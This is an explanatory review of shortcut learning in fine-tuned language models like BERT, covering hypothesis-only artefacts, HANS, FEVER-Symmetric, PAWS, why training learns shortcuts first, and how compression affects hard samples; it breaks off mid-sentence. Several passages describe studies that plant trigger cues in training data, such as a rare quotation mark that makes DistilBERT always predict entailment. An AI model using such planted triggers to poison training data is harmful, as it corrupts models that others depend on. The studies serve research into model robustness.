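# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models and sample-uncertainty regularisation

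## What shortcut samples are and how they are found

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model bases its answers on a feature that predicts the correct label in its training data but does not predict it reliably elsewhere. Such a model scores well on test questions that resemble the training data and poorly on questions where the feature no longer helps. The problem occurs across machine learning, but much of the research on it concerns language models that classify pairs of sentences. Several groups have tried to correct it in these models by finding the training samples that a model can answer using a shortcut, then giving those samples less weight or training the model to be less confident about them. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of this kind for compressed models,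 which estimates how unstable models are on each training sample and uses that estimate to decide how confident the final model should be.

One example comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct answer is entailment. A model can find it by working out who paid whom, or by the much cruder rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

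The rule fails on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis again occurs in the premise, so the rule gives "entailment", but it was the actor who paid the doctor. A test made up of pairs like the first cannot be used to tell which method a model uses.

### Fine-tuning, confidence and loss

Most of the models in this research are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has about 110 million weights. In pretraining, BERT learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text by filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled data for one task. A small new layer on top of the pretrained network produces one score per label. In NLI, the labels are usually entailment, contradiction and neutral.

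The softmax function turns these scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a probability of about 0.79 for the first label and a little over 0.10 for each of the others. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a sample with correct label $y$ is

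$$L = -\log p_y$$

A probability of 0.99 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the model reached it by parsing the sentence or by counting shared words. A shortcut that works on most of the training data therefore lowers the loss on those examples, usually early in training.

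Ordinary testing does not catch this. Researchers normally split one body of data into training and test parts, so a cue that predicts the label in one part also predicts it in the other. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for this in-distribution testing as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing covers every case where the two distributions differ, including a change of topic or vocabulary. The OOD tests that matter for shortcuts are narrower, because their builders break the link between one particular cue and the label.

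### What "easy" and "hard" mean

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The survey by Du and colleagues lists several kinds. Single words can predict the label, as negation words do for contradiction, and so can a large overlap in words between two texts. A text's style can also correlate with its label. In question answering, the answer may always be in the same sentence of the passage.

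A shortcut sample, also called an "easy" or "biased" sample, is one that a model can answer correctly from a shortcut alone. Whether a sample counts as one depends on the shortcut. The example of the judge and the actor is a shortcut sample for word overlap, but a rule about negation words doesn't apply to it. A shortcut sample still has a correct label and may well contain something worth learning.

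"Hard" is a looser word, and it covers three situations that call for different treatment.

A sample may not contain the shortcut. The guidelines for SNLI, an NLI dataset from Stanford, showed annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the contradicting hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". The hypothesis has no negation word, so the negation cue neither helps nor hurts. Samples without a given cue can be very common. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 samples in which word overlap predicts a label, out of 392,702 in the training set of MNLI, a larger dataset that covers many genres of text.

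A shortcut can also point to the wrong label, as it does with the doctor and the actor. Of those 2,419 overlap samples in MNLI, 2,158 support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. One contradicting sample pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. These are weaker evidence against the rule, because a model could keep it and add a second shortcut to cover them.

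*HypoNLI* (2020) tries to distinguish misleading cues from absent ones. It sorts test samples by whether strong cues in the hypothesis agree or conflict with the correct label. With the threshold it uses for MNLI, the two groups together contain 1,442 samples, about 15% of the matched development set, and the rest belong to neither group.

Finally, the label may be wrong, or people may disagree about it. For *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) asked five people to judge whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases. One pair was "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters answered no and two answered yes. Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out of their experiments, but not every dataset has five ratings per sample. A training method that puts more weight on whatever a model gets wrong will also put more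 weight on mislabelled and ambiguous samples, where the extra weight does harm.

### The hypothesis-only split of MNLI

Many shortcuts come from the way people wrote the data. For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a premise and had to write three sentences, called hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that is definitely not true (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers relied on a few quick strategies. To write an entailed hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or removed details. They often added a purpose or a cause to make a hypothesis neutral, and a negation to make it a contradiction. Length also differed by label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis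 had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The guidelines given to workers probably strengthened these patterns. Their example of an entailed hypothesis used the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment in the data.

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. They measured them by training fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. A model that never sees the premise cannot be doing inference, so it should do no better than always giving the most common label. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the matched MNLI test set, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for that baseline.

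The same classifier gives a way to sort samples. Those it answers correctly are "easy" and the others "hard". All the full NLI models that Gururangan and colleagues then tested did much better on the easy part. The strongest of them scored 87.6% on the easy samples of matched MNLI and 64.1% on the hard ones. Du and colleagues use a split of this kind on the MNLI development set in their compression study, with 5,488 easy samples and 4,302 hard ones. (The two add up to 9,790, which is 25 short of the full set.)

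One weakness of the method is that it counts lucky guesses as easy. With three labels, a classifier that finds no cue in a hypothesis will still be right about one time in three, so about one such sample lands in the easy group for every two that land in the hard group. If all 4,302 hard samples arose this way, about 2,150 of the 5,488 easy samples (39%) would be lucky guesses. The true number is probably lower, because some hard samples contain a cue that misled the classifier. Because the easy group still includes lucky guesses, comparing the two groups understates any difference the shortcut makes.

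The hard group is imperfect too, because it can still contain shortcut samples. Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can create new artefacts. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed samples, so it begins to predict those labels instead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise, and it solved 15% of the SNLI samples previously classed as hard. More importantly for NLI, a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap with the premise, which it never sees, so the hard group can include samples that the overlap rule answers correctly.

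The split also cannot show whether a model that sees the whole input relies on a shortcut. A high hypothesis-only score proves that the data contains one, but finding out whether a given model uses it takes a separate test. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on samples whose context had been edited so that a partial-input model was bound to fail. Models that saw the whole input still got most of these samples right.

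Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on data from other models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar artefacts.

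### HANS: breaking the link between overlap and entailment

HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built for models trained on MNLI, tests for the overlap shortcut, which a hypothesis-only classifier misses. It targets three versions of the overlap rule, each a special case of the one before. Under the broadest, any hypothesis made up of words from the premise is entailed. The second requires those words to be consecutive in the premise, and wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The third requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, and wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

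McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each version, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 samples from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, "non-entailment", because the two were often hard to tell apart in their sentences, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly perform or undergo every action, which stops a model from succeeding by rejecting odd sentences.

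BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the entailed half of HANS it scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the version of the rule, but on the other half it scored only 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions. The average over all six groups is about 55%, which is close to chance even though BERT was not guessing but answering "entailment" almost every time. An overall HANS score a few points above 50% is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for the two halves. Crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% on the entailed samples and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97% overall, so the labels are sound, although the sentences are difficult for untrained readers.

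### FEVER and its symmetric sets

FEVER is a dataset for fact verification. Each sample has a claim and a piece of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. The version that most of this research uses has 242,911 training samples and 16,664 development samples.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without any evidence. It scored 61.7%, against 33.3% for always giving the most common label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports almost the same figure, 61.5%, for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. With the evidence included, RoBERTa reached 88.9%. Evidence therefore matters on FEVER, but a model can score well above the 33.3% baseline from the wording of the claims alone.

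To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked word pairs by local mutual information, which for a phrase $w$ and a label $l$ is

$$LMI(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. The top phrase for "refutes" was "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, as were 90% of the occurrences of "yet to". This again came from the annotators, who often made a false claim by negating a true one. Knowledge of the world could also explain the claim-only score, since anyone who knows the subject can tell that some claims are false. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training an older model with random word vectors, which carry no such knowledge. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% with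 pretrained vectors.

In their symmetric test set, each claim occurs once with each label, so the claim alone does not predict the label. One original claim is "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life", and the evidence, which places him in a Los Angeles street gang, refutes it. The researchers wrote a second claim, that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and second evidence, that he was born in Havana and never left the country. The new evidence refutes the new claim but supports the original one, and the original evidence supports the new claim.

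This turns 239 original pairs into 956, of which 717 are new. The first version of the test set contains those 717. A later version, available on Schuster, Shah and colleagues' data page, has 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Du and colleagues give 712 for both versions. Researchers usually put the chance level at 50%, since neither version contains "not enough information" samples.

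For the first version, though, 50% is a poor baseline. That version leaves out the original pairs, so each old claim appears only once, with its label reversed. A model that reads only the claim and had classified all the original pairs correctly would get every old claim wrong. It would get exactly half of the pairs with new claims right, for a total of one third. Schuster and colleagues had picked only original pairs that NSMN, the leading system of the time, classified correctly. NSMN scored 58.7% on the new pairs, far below its 81.8% on the ordinary development set but well above the one third that a claim-only model would have scored.

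### Quora questions and PAWS

The third training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), with about 364,000 training pairs and 40,000 development pairs. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Word overlap is again the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP that use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so very few examples in the data show that word order can change a question's meaning.

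In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a bias-only model to measure how many samples the shortcut can solve. This is a weak classifier that is given only features such as the share of words the two sentences have in common. It classified almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly, but 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates, so a constant answer would already get those right. The model's confidence is more informative. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the QQP pairs, but for only 12% of MNLI samples. Using probability instead of accuracy also helps exclude lucky guesses, which seldom come with high confidence. Like the hypothesis-only split, this method requires someone to name the shortcut in advance, which more automatic methods try to avoid.

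PAWS, the test for QQP, consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues produced most of the non-paraphrases with a program that tagged the words of a sentence by type, shuffled words of the same type, and kept the result if a language model rated it nearly as natural as the original. People then corrected the sentences and judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The two test sets are PAWS-QQP, with 677 pairs from Quora, and PAWS-Wiki, with 8,000 pairs from Wikipedia. After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on PAWS-QQP.

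The score a model can get by always giving the same answer varies across the five test sets. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022), a study of pruned BERT models, reports the class shares used for the last column.

| Test set | Training set | Rule that stops working | Samples | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MNLI | Shared words mean entailment | 30,000 | 50% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER | The wording of the claim gives the label | 717 | 52.9% ("supports") |
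| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | FEVER | The wording of the claim gives the label | 712 | 50% |
| PAWS-QQP | QQP | Shared words mean duplicate | 677 | 71.8% ("non-duplicate") |
| PAWS-Wiki | QQP | Shared words mean duplicate | 8,000 | 55.8% ("non-duplicate") |

### Why accuracy on PAWS-QQP misleads

PAWS-QQP contains mostly non-paraphrases because Zhang and colleagues made it by swapping words, which usually changes a sentence's meaning. For the Wikipedia sentences, they restored the balance with back translation, translating a sentence into German and back to get a reworded version with the same meaning. They skipped this step for PAWS-QQP because their translation models handled Quora questions badly.

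As a result, a program that always answers "non-duplicate" scores 71.8%. In the compression study by Du and colleagues, accuracy on PAWS-QQP is between 30.7% and 34.7% for the full BERT model, all the compressed models and all the methods meant to repair them. These scores are at least 37 points below the constant "non-duplicate" answer and at least 15 below a coin toss. They are just above the 28.2% that comes from always answering "duplicate".

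Utama and colleagues report accuracy for each class separately, and their results show that their BERT model labelled most PAWS pairs as duplicates. It recognised 96.9% of the duplicates but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. With the class proportions in PAWS-QQP, those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 34%.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a model labels every pair a duplicate, then switches to "non-duplicate" on a random tenth of the pairs. It gains 7.2 points on the non-duplicates and loses 2.8 on the duplicates, so its accuracy rises by 4.4 points even though it is no better at telling the two apart. The best and worst models in the compression study differ by 4.0 points. A gain of one or two points on PAWS-QQP could therefore mean that a model makes more use of word order, or only that it predicts "non-duplicate" slightly more often. PAWS-Wiki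 has a milder form of the same problem. Scores in the study range from 45.4% to 48.9%, while always predicting the more common label gives 55.8%.

Because of this problem, Liu and colleagues replaced accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results by class size. This only partly solves the problem, because always answering "non-duplicate" still earns a score of about 60% on PAWS-QQP. They acknowledge that the imbalance may still affect the results and advise readers to check the in-distribution score as well. Reporting the two classes separately, as Utama and colleagues do, is simpler and shows whether a model has improved on non-duplicates only by getting worse on duplicates.

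## Why fine-tuning learns the shortcut first

A shortcut can lower the average training loss a good deal even if it gives the wrong answer on some of the samples.

Suppose a task has two labels and 100 training samples. A shortcut points to the correct label in 90 of them and to the wrong label in the other 10. Before training, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and every sample has a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If the model then learns the shortcut and nothing else, and gives a probability $q$ to the label the shortcut points to, the mean loss is

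$$\bar{L}(q) = -0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$$

The lowest value is 0.325, at $q = 0.9$. At that point, the model has removed more than half of its loss without learning anything about the task. Each of the 90 shortcut samples now has a loss of 0.105 and each of the 10 hard samples has a loss of 2.303, so the hard samples make up about 71% of the remaining loss.

The model's confidence in the shortcut's label, $q$, stops rising at 0.9 because the effects of the 90 shortcut samples and the 10 hard samples on the loss then cancel. A slight increase in the model's score for that label lowers the loss of each shortcut sample in proportion to $1-q$ and raises the loss of each hard sample in proportion to $q$. At the start both quantities are 0.5, so the total decrease outweighs the total increase by 45 to 5. At $q = 0.9$ the totals, $90 \times 0.1$ and $10 \times 0.9$, are both 9. Raising $q$ further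 would increase the mean loss, which is back up to 0.470 at $q = 0.99$.

The model learns the shortcut first because the shortcut is simpler. Whether a hypothesis contains "not" depends on one word, while entailment depends on how the words of two sentences relate. The survey by Du and colleagues calls this preference for simple features simplicity bias. Average loss alone would favour a feature that captured the real task. Such a feature would predict all 100 labels, and the same calculation gives it an initial push of 50, compared with a net 40 for the shortcut. If both features were equally easy to compute, the model would learn the real one faster.

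LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. In their data, the label depends on whether two input coordinates are equal, so neither coordinate is informative alone. A third coordinate simply agrees with the label in most samples. Early in training, the weights on both features grow by a similar factor at each step, but the shortcut has a much larger head start, which increases with the number of input coordinates. Its growth later follows

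$$w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w^{(t)}\,(1 - \lambda - c^{(t)})$$

where $w$ is the weight on the shortcut, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the share of samples that contradict the shortcut, and $c$ the model's typical confidence in the shortcut's label. Growth stops when $c = 1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ that is a confidence of 0.9, as in the example above. By then the model classifies most samples confidently, so their gradients are small, and the real feature grows very slowly. The full proof applies only when $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the number of coordinates grows, meaning that almost no samples contradict the shortcut.

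### Memorising the exceptions

To lower the remaining loss in the example, the model has to treat the 10 hard samples differently from the other 90. It can do this by learning the task or by memorising the 10, using whatever is unusual about each, such as a name or a rare word. Both solutions bring the training loss close to zero. Once the model has memorised the hard samples, they no longer limit its confidence in the shortcut to 0.9, so it can lower the loss further by raising that confidence, but it will still get new hard samples wrong.

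Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a setup very close to this one. Their shortcut matched the label in 90% of training samples and 50% of test samples, and they made it five times as large as the real feature so that models would learn it faster. In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the real feature to fit the training samples where the shortcut failed. It ended up classifying test samples correctly whether or not the shortcut matched the label. In the other version, each input also carried its own random noise. The model used this noise to memorise the samples where the shortcut failed, which brought the training loss to zero and left no error to push it towards the real feature.

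Real sentences contain details that distinguish one sample from another, and BERT has ample capacity to memorise them. But a model with that capacity could also learn the task and memorise the few samples it still gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that large models tend towards the solution that requires less memorising. They tested this on 3,000 synthetic samples with a very clear shortcut, which held in 90% of cases, and a noisy real signal. Relying on the shortcut leaves 300 samples to memorise. At the noise level they chose, even the best rule based on the real signal alone would misclassify about 16% of samples, leaving roughly 480 to memorise.

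The largest models in that experiment had an error of about 55% on the worst-performing group of test samples, even though Sagawa and colleagues had given the minority groups extra weight in training. The lowest error on that group, 28.5%, came from a smaller model that could not fit all the training data. When the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, larger models did better than smaller ones on every group.

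*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority samples but hardly affect it on majority samples. Test accuracy on minority samples stays poor, so high training accuracy on hard samples is weak evidence that a model has learned the task.

### Planting a shortcut in MNLI

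This process is hard to track with natural shortcuts, because samples with a given cue also differ from the rest in other ways. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoided the problem by adding an artificial cue to MNLI. They put a number in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the training samples, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. Depending on the run, the number matched the correct label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these samples.

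They then fine-tuned BERT and tested it repeatedly on two versions of the test data, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong. Within the first 10,000 training steps, accuracy rose to 100% on the first version and fell to almost 0% on the second. The pattern appeared in all four runs and was clearer when the number was right more often.

A model can produce such extreme accuracies with only moderate probabilities. If the number indicates the correct label 60% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other two labels, a model that uses only the number does best by giving the indicated label a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. That model would score 100% on one version and 0% on the other. Utama and colleagues found low confidence early in training. After one pass over 5,000 samples, most predictions had a probability of around 0.4, only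 slightly above the 0.33 of a random guess. Three passes over 2,000 samples produced a much more confident model, which they used to identify shortcut samples for training objectives that reduce their influence.

The number is also an unusually easy cue because it always appears in the same place and has no other meaning, whereas BERT has to compare two sentences to use word overlap. The experiment shows that BERT can learn to depend on a simple cue very quickly, even one that is wrong in 40% of cases, but natural shortcuts may take longer to learn.

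### Word statistics and early learning

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for the same behaviour using cues already in MNLI and FEVER. They report that models rely more on words strongly associated with a label, and that they learn these words very early in training.

For each label, Du and colleagues ranked every word by its local mutual information, the measure that Schuster and colleagues applied to phrases in FEVER. A few words have high values, and a long tail has low ones. The top 5%, which Du and colleagues call the head, consists mostly of function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. The tail holds most of the words that carry a sentence's specific content.

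To find out which words the model relied on, they used integrated gradients, a method that gives each word a score for its contribution to a prediction:

$$g(x) = (x - x_0)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\!\left(x_0 + \frac{k}{m}(x - x_0)\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the set of word vectors, $x_0$ is a blank input of zeros, and $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The method moves from the blank input to the real one in $m$ equal steps (50 in this study). It averages how strongly the probability responds to each part of the input over these steps, then multiplies each average by the total change in that part. A word's score is the length of its resulting vector.

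The table gives the share of training samples in which at least one of the highest-scoring words belonged to the head.

| Words considered | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Two highest | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Three highest | 66.0% | 31.44% |

Du and colleagues take this as a strong preference for the head. But the percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often a randomly chosen word would belong to the head. The head contains only 5% of the distinct words, but these include some of the most common words in English, so they make up far more than 5% of a typical sentence. If they made up a quarter of the text, picking words at random would roughly match the 25.3% for MNLI.

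The location of the highest-scoring word gives stronger evidence. In MNLI, this word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailment samples, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral samples. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 99.4% of supported and 99.9% of refuted samples. Hypotheses and claims are usually shorter than their paired premises and evidence, so a word chosen at random would more often come from the premise or evidence. Annotators wrote the hypotheses and claims, and these texts contain the artefacts.

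However, Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to a network they added on top of BERT, not to BERT itself. That network's inputs are BERT's output vectors, and the vector at each position already contains information from the rest of both sentences. A high score for a word in the hypothesis could therefore partly reflect the premise.

To test whether models learn shortcuts early, the researchers compared each model after its first epoch (one pass over the training data) with the same model at the end of training. They gave a sample a higher shortcut score if the prediction was the same at both points and the word scores were similar, and also if one of its two highest-scoring words was in the head. They then split the MNLI training set into equal halves by this score and trained a model for one epoch, on one half and then the other. When the shortcut half came first, validation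 loss fell quickly, then rose again while the model trained on the other, harder half.

This result follows partly from the method, which gives high scores to samples whose predictions settle in the first epoch and so selects samples that the model learns quickly. The training procedure also kept BERT's own weights fixed for the first epoch, so only the network on top was learning. The hard half probably includes more mislabelled and ambiguous samples, which could raise the validation loss even without a shortcut. The numbers that Utama and colleagues planted in MNLI give cleaner evidence about learning order.

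Du and colleagues also planted a shortcut, putting a rare type of quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment samples, or about 3% of MNLI. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they added the mark to every sample in a test set, the model answered "entailment" every time. Its accuracy on the ordinary validation set was 81.96%, compared with 82.37% for a model trained without the mark, so normal testing would have missed the problem. Unlike the planted numbers, this mark hardly ever appeared with another label, so the model had almost no samples from which to learn that it was unreliable.

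In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how reliance on a planted cue changes over five epochs. He added a token that gave away the label to 80% of the training samples and fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on sentiment and question-answering tasks. The token's share of the total word score peaked near the third epoch. With his batch size, that is about 1,600 steps on the sentiment data, still early compared with the 10,000 steps on MNLI.

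Validation samples had no such token, and accuracy on them remained high throughout. Training with the token did lower accuracy, but this is visible only by comparison with the same models trained without it, whose best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points higher. The models had learned a good deal about the task alongside the shortcut.

### The few samples that contradict a shortcut

In the example of 100 samples, only the 10 exceptions push the model to learn more than the shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined how much such samples matter. They found 727 samples in the MNLI training set (less than 0.2%) in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, had found 261. QQP has 247 pairs of questions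 that use the same words but are not duplicates.

Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed samples from the MNLI training set, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random samples had no such effect. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 samples, the models must also have been learning from samples with high but incomplete overlap.

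Pretraining made these samples more useful. When trained on the full training set, BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, pretrained BERT 62.5%, and the large version of RoBERTa 77.1%. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models do worse on minority groups, which seems to conflict with these scores. But larger language models differ in more than their capacity to memorise. They have already learned a lot about sentence structure from pretraining, so they can use a few hundred exceptions to learn when word order matters.

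The small number of exceptions also helps explain why longer training can raise accuracy outside the training distribution. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on the MNLI development set stopped rising after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept improving until about the tenth. The loss on non-entailed training samples with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. A researcher who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off will therefore stop before the model has fit these samples.

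The theory by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests how the delay depends on the number of exceptions. In a simplified model with one neuron, once the shortcut has reached its final strength, the weight on the real feature grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is 0.40 if 10% of samples contradict the shortcut, 0.09 if 1% do, and 0.014 if 0.1% do. So even a model that eventually learns the real feature takes much longer to do so when there are fewer exceptions.

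Exceptions also vary in difficulty. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on samples from HANS, accuracy soon reached 100%. With 11,990 training pairs from PAWS-QQP, it reached only about 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated than the HANS templates, and the 247 exceptions in QQP are probably too few to teach a harder distinction. Even after longer training, BERT scored only 36.1% on PAWS-QQP, a gain of less than three points that means little on such an unbalanced test.

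Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, reproduced BERT's late improvement on HANS. To see what changed inside the model, they searched for the smallest parts of it that could match its accuracy on MNLI. Nine attention heads, the components that pass information between words, appeared in every part they found, including those that failed on HANS. Four of these heads linked words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to detect overlap. All nine were already present before the model began to improve on HANS.

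The model kept these heads and added others that used their output. When Bhaskar and colleagues disabled heads from the original nine, accuracy on HANS fell sharply. Removing the parts of BERT that detect the shortcut therefore doesn't make it more reliable, because its better answers also depend on them.

### Exceptions to the usual order

Several later studies qualify the idea that models learn the shortcut before the task. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data in which they could set the complexity of both the shortcut and the real feature. Simpler and more reliable shortcuts delayed learning of the real feature. But when both features consisted of a series of steps of increasing difficulty, the network learned parts of each at the same time. Methods that identify shortcut samples by checking what a model gets right early in training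 can therefore also pick out samples that the model has learned properly. The networks kept the shortcut even after they had learned the real feature well.

Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same in simulations where enough samples contradicted the shortcut. BERT, with its shared heads, appears to work differently, so these results from small networks may not apply to it.

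The training procedure may also affect how much a model relies on the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut. The classifiers learned colour first and shape later. Adding noise to the images increased reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the real feature. The theory assumes that the network has already formed a separate part for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut dominates under batch training too, but their proof requires very large batches, so the two results do not directly conflict.

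The effect of longer training is less clear for large generative models. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 to 20 billion weights on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Scores on several tests in other areas, such as programming and science, fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting point over eight epochs. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 samples gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, while one pass over 20,000 samples gave 46.8%. Training for 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate made scores fall again.

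*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Out-of-distribution accuracy peaked early, for example a fifth of the way through fine-tuning, and then declined while in-distribution accuracy kept rising. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found a similar decline while the loss on in-distribution test data was still falling.

The benefit Tu and colleagues found came from training samples that contradicted the overlap rule. Extra epochs gave BERT more chances to learn from them. If the training data contain nothing that contradicts a shortcut, more epochs cannot correct it and may strengthen it. The tests on large models also measure more than shortcut learning, since a model can lose accuracy in a new subject without having relied on any shortcut.

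## How pruning and distillation affect hard samples

Compression makes a model smaller so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Developers usually check a compressed model on in-distribution data, so they would not notice a drop in performance confined to hard samples.

Du and colleagues looked for such a loss in BERT-base in a 2023 compression study. They compared the full model with pruned and distilled versions on MNLI, FEVER and QQP. They trained every model for five epochs at the same learning rate and averaged each score over three runs.

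### Pruning and distillation

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least to the output. Iterative magnitude pruning removes some weights during fine-tuning, lets the remaining ones adjust, and repeats this until a chosen share of the weights, called the sparsity, is zero.

Du and colleagues pruned only BERT's 12 transformer layers, not its word vectors. Those layers hold about 84 million of the model's 110 million weights. The model sizes in the paper don't fit this, because the size given for 40% sparsity is 65.4 million weights, which is 60% of the whole model. Calculated the same way, the sparsest model, at 85%, would have about 16 million weights, fewer than the 25 million or so that were never pruned. The percentages probably refer to the transformer layers alone, in which case the 40% model keeps about 75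 million weights.

Structured pruning removes whole components. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. To rank them, Du and colleagues attached a mask variable $\xi_h$ to each head $h$ and measured how strongly the loss responds to it, averaged over the data:

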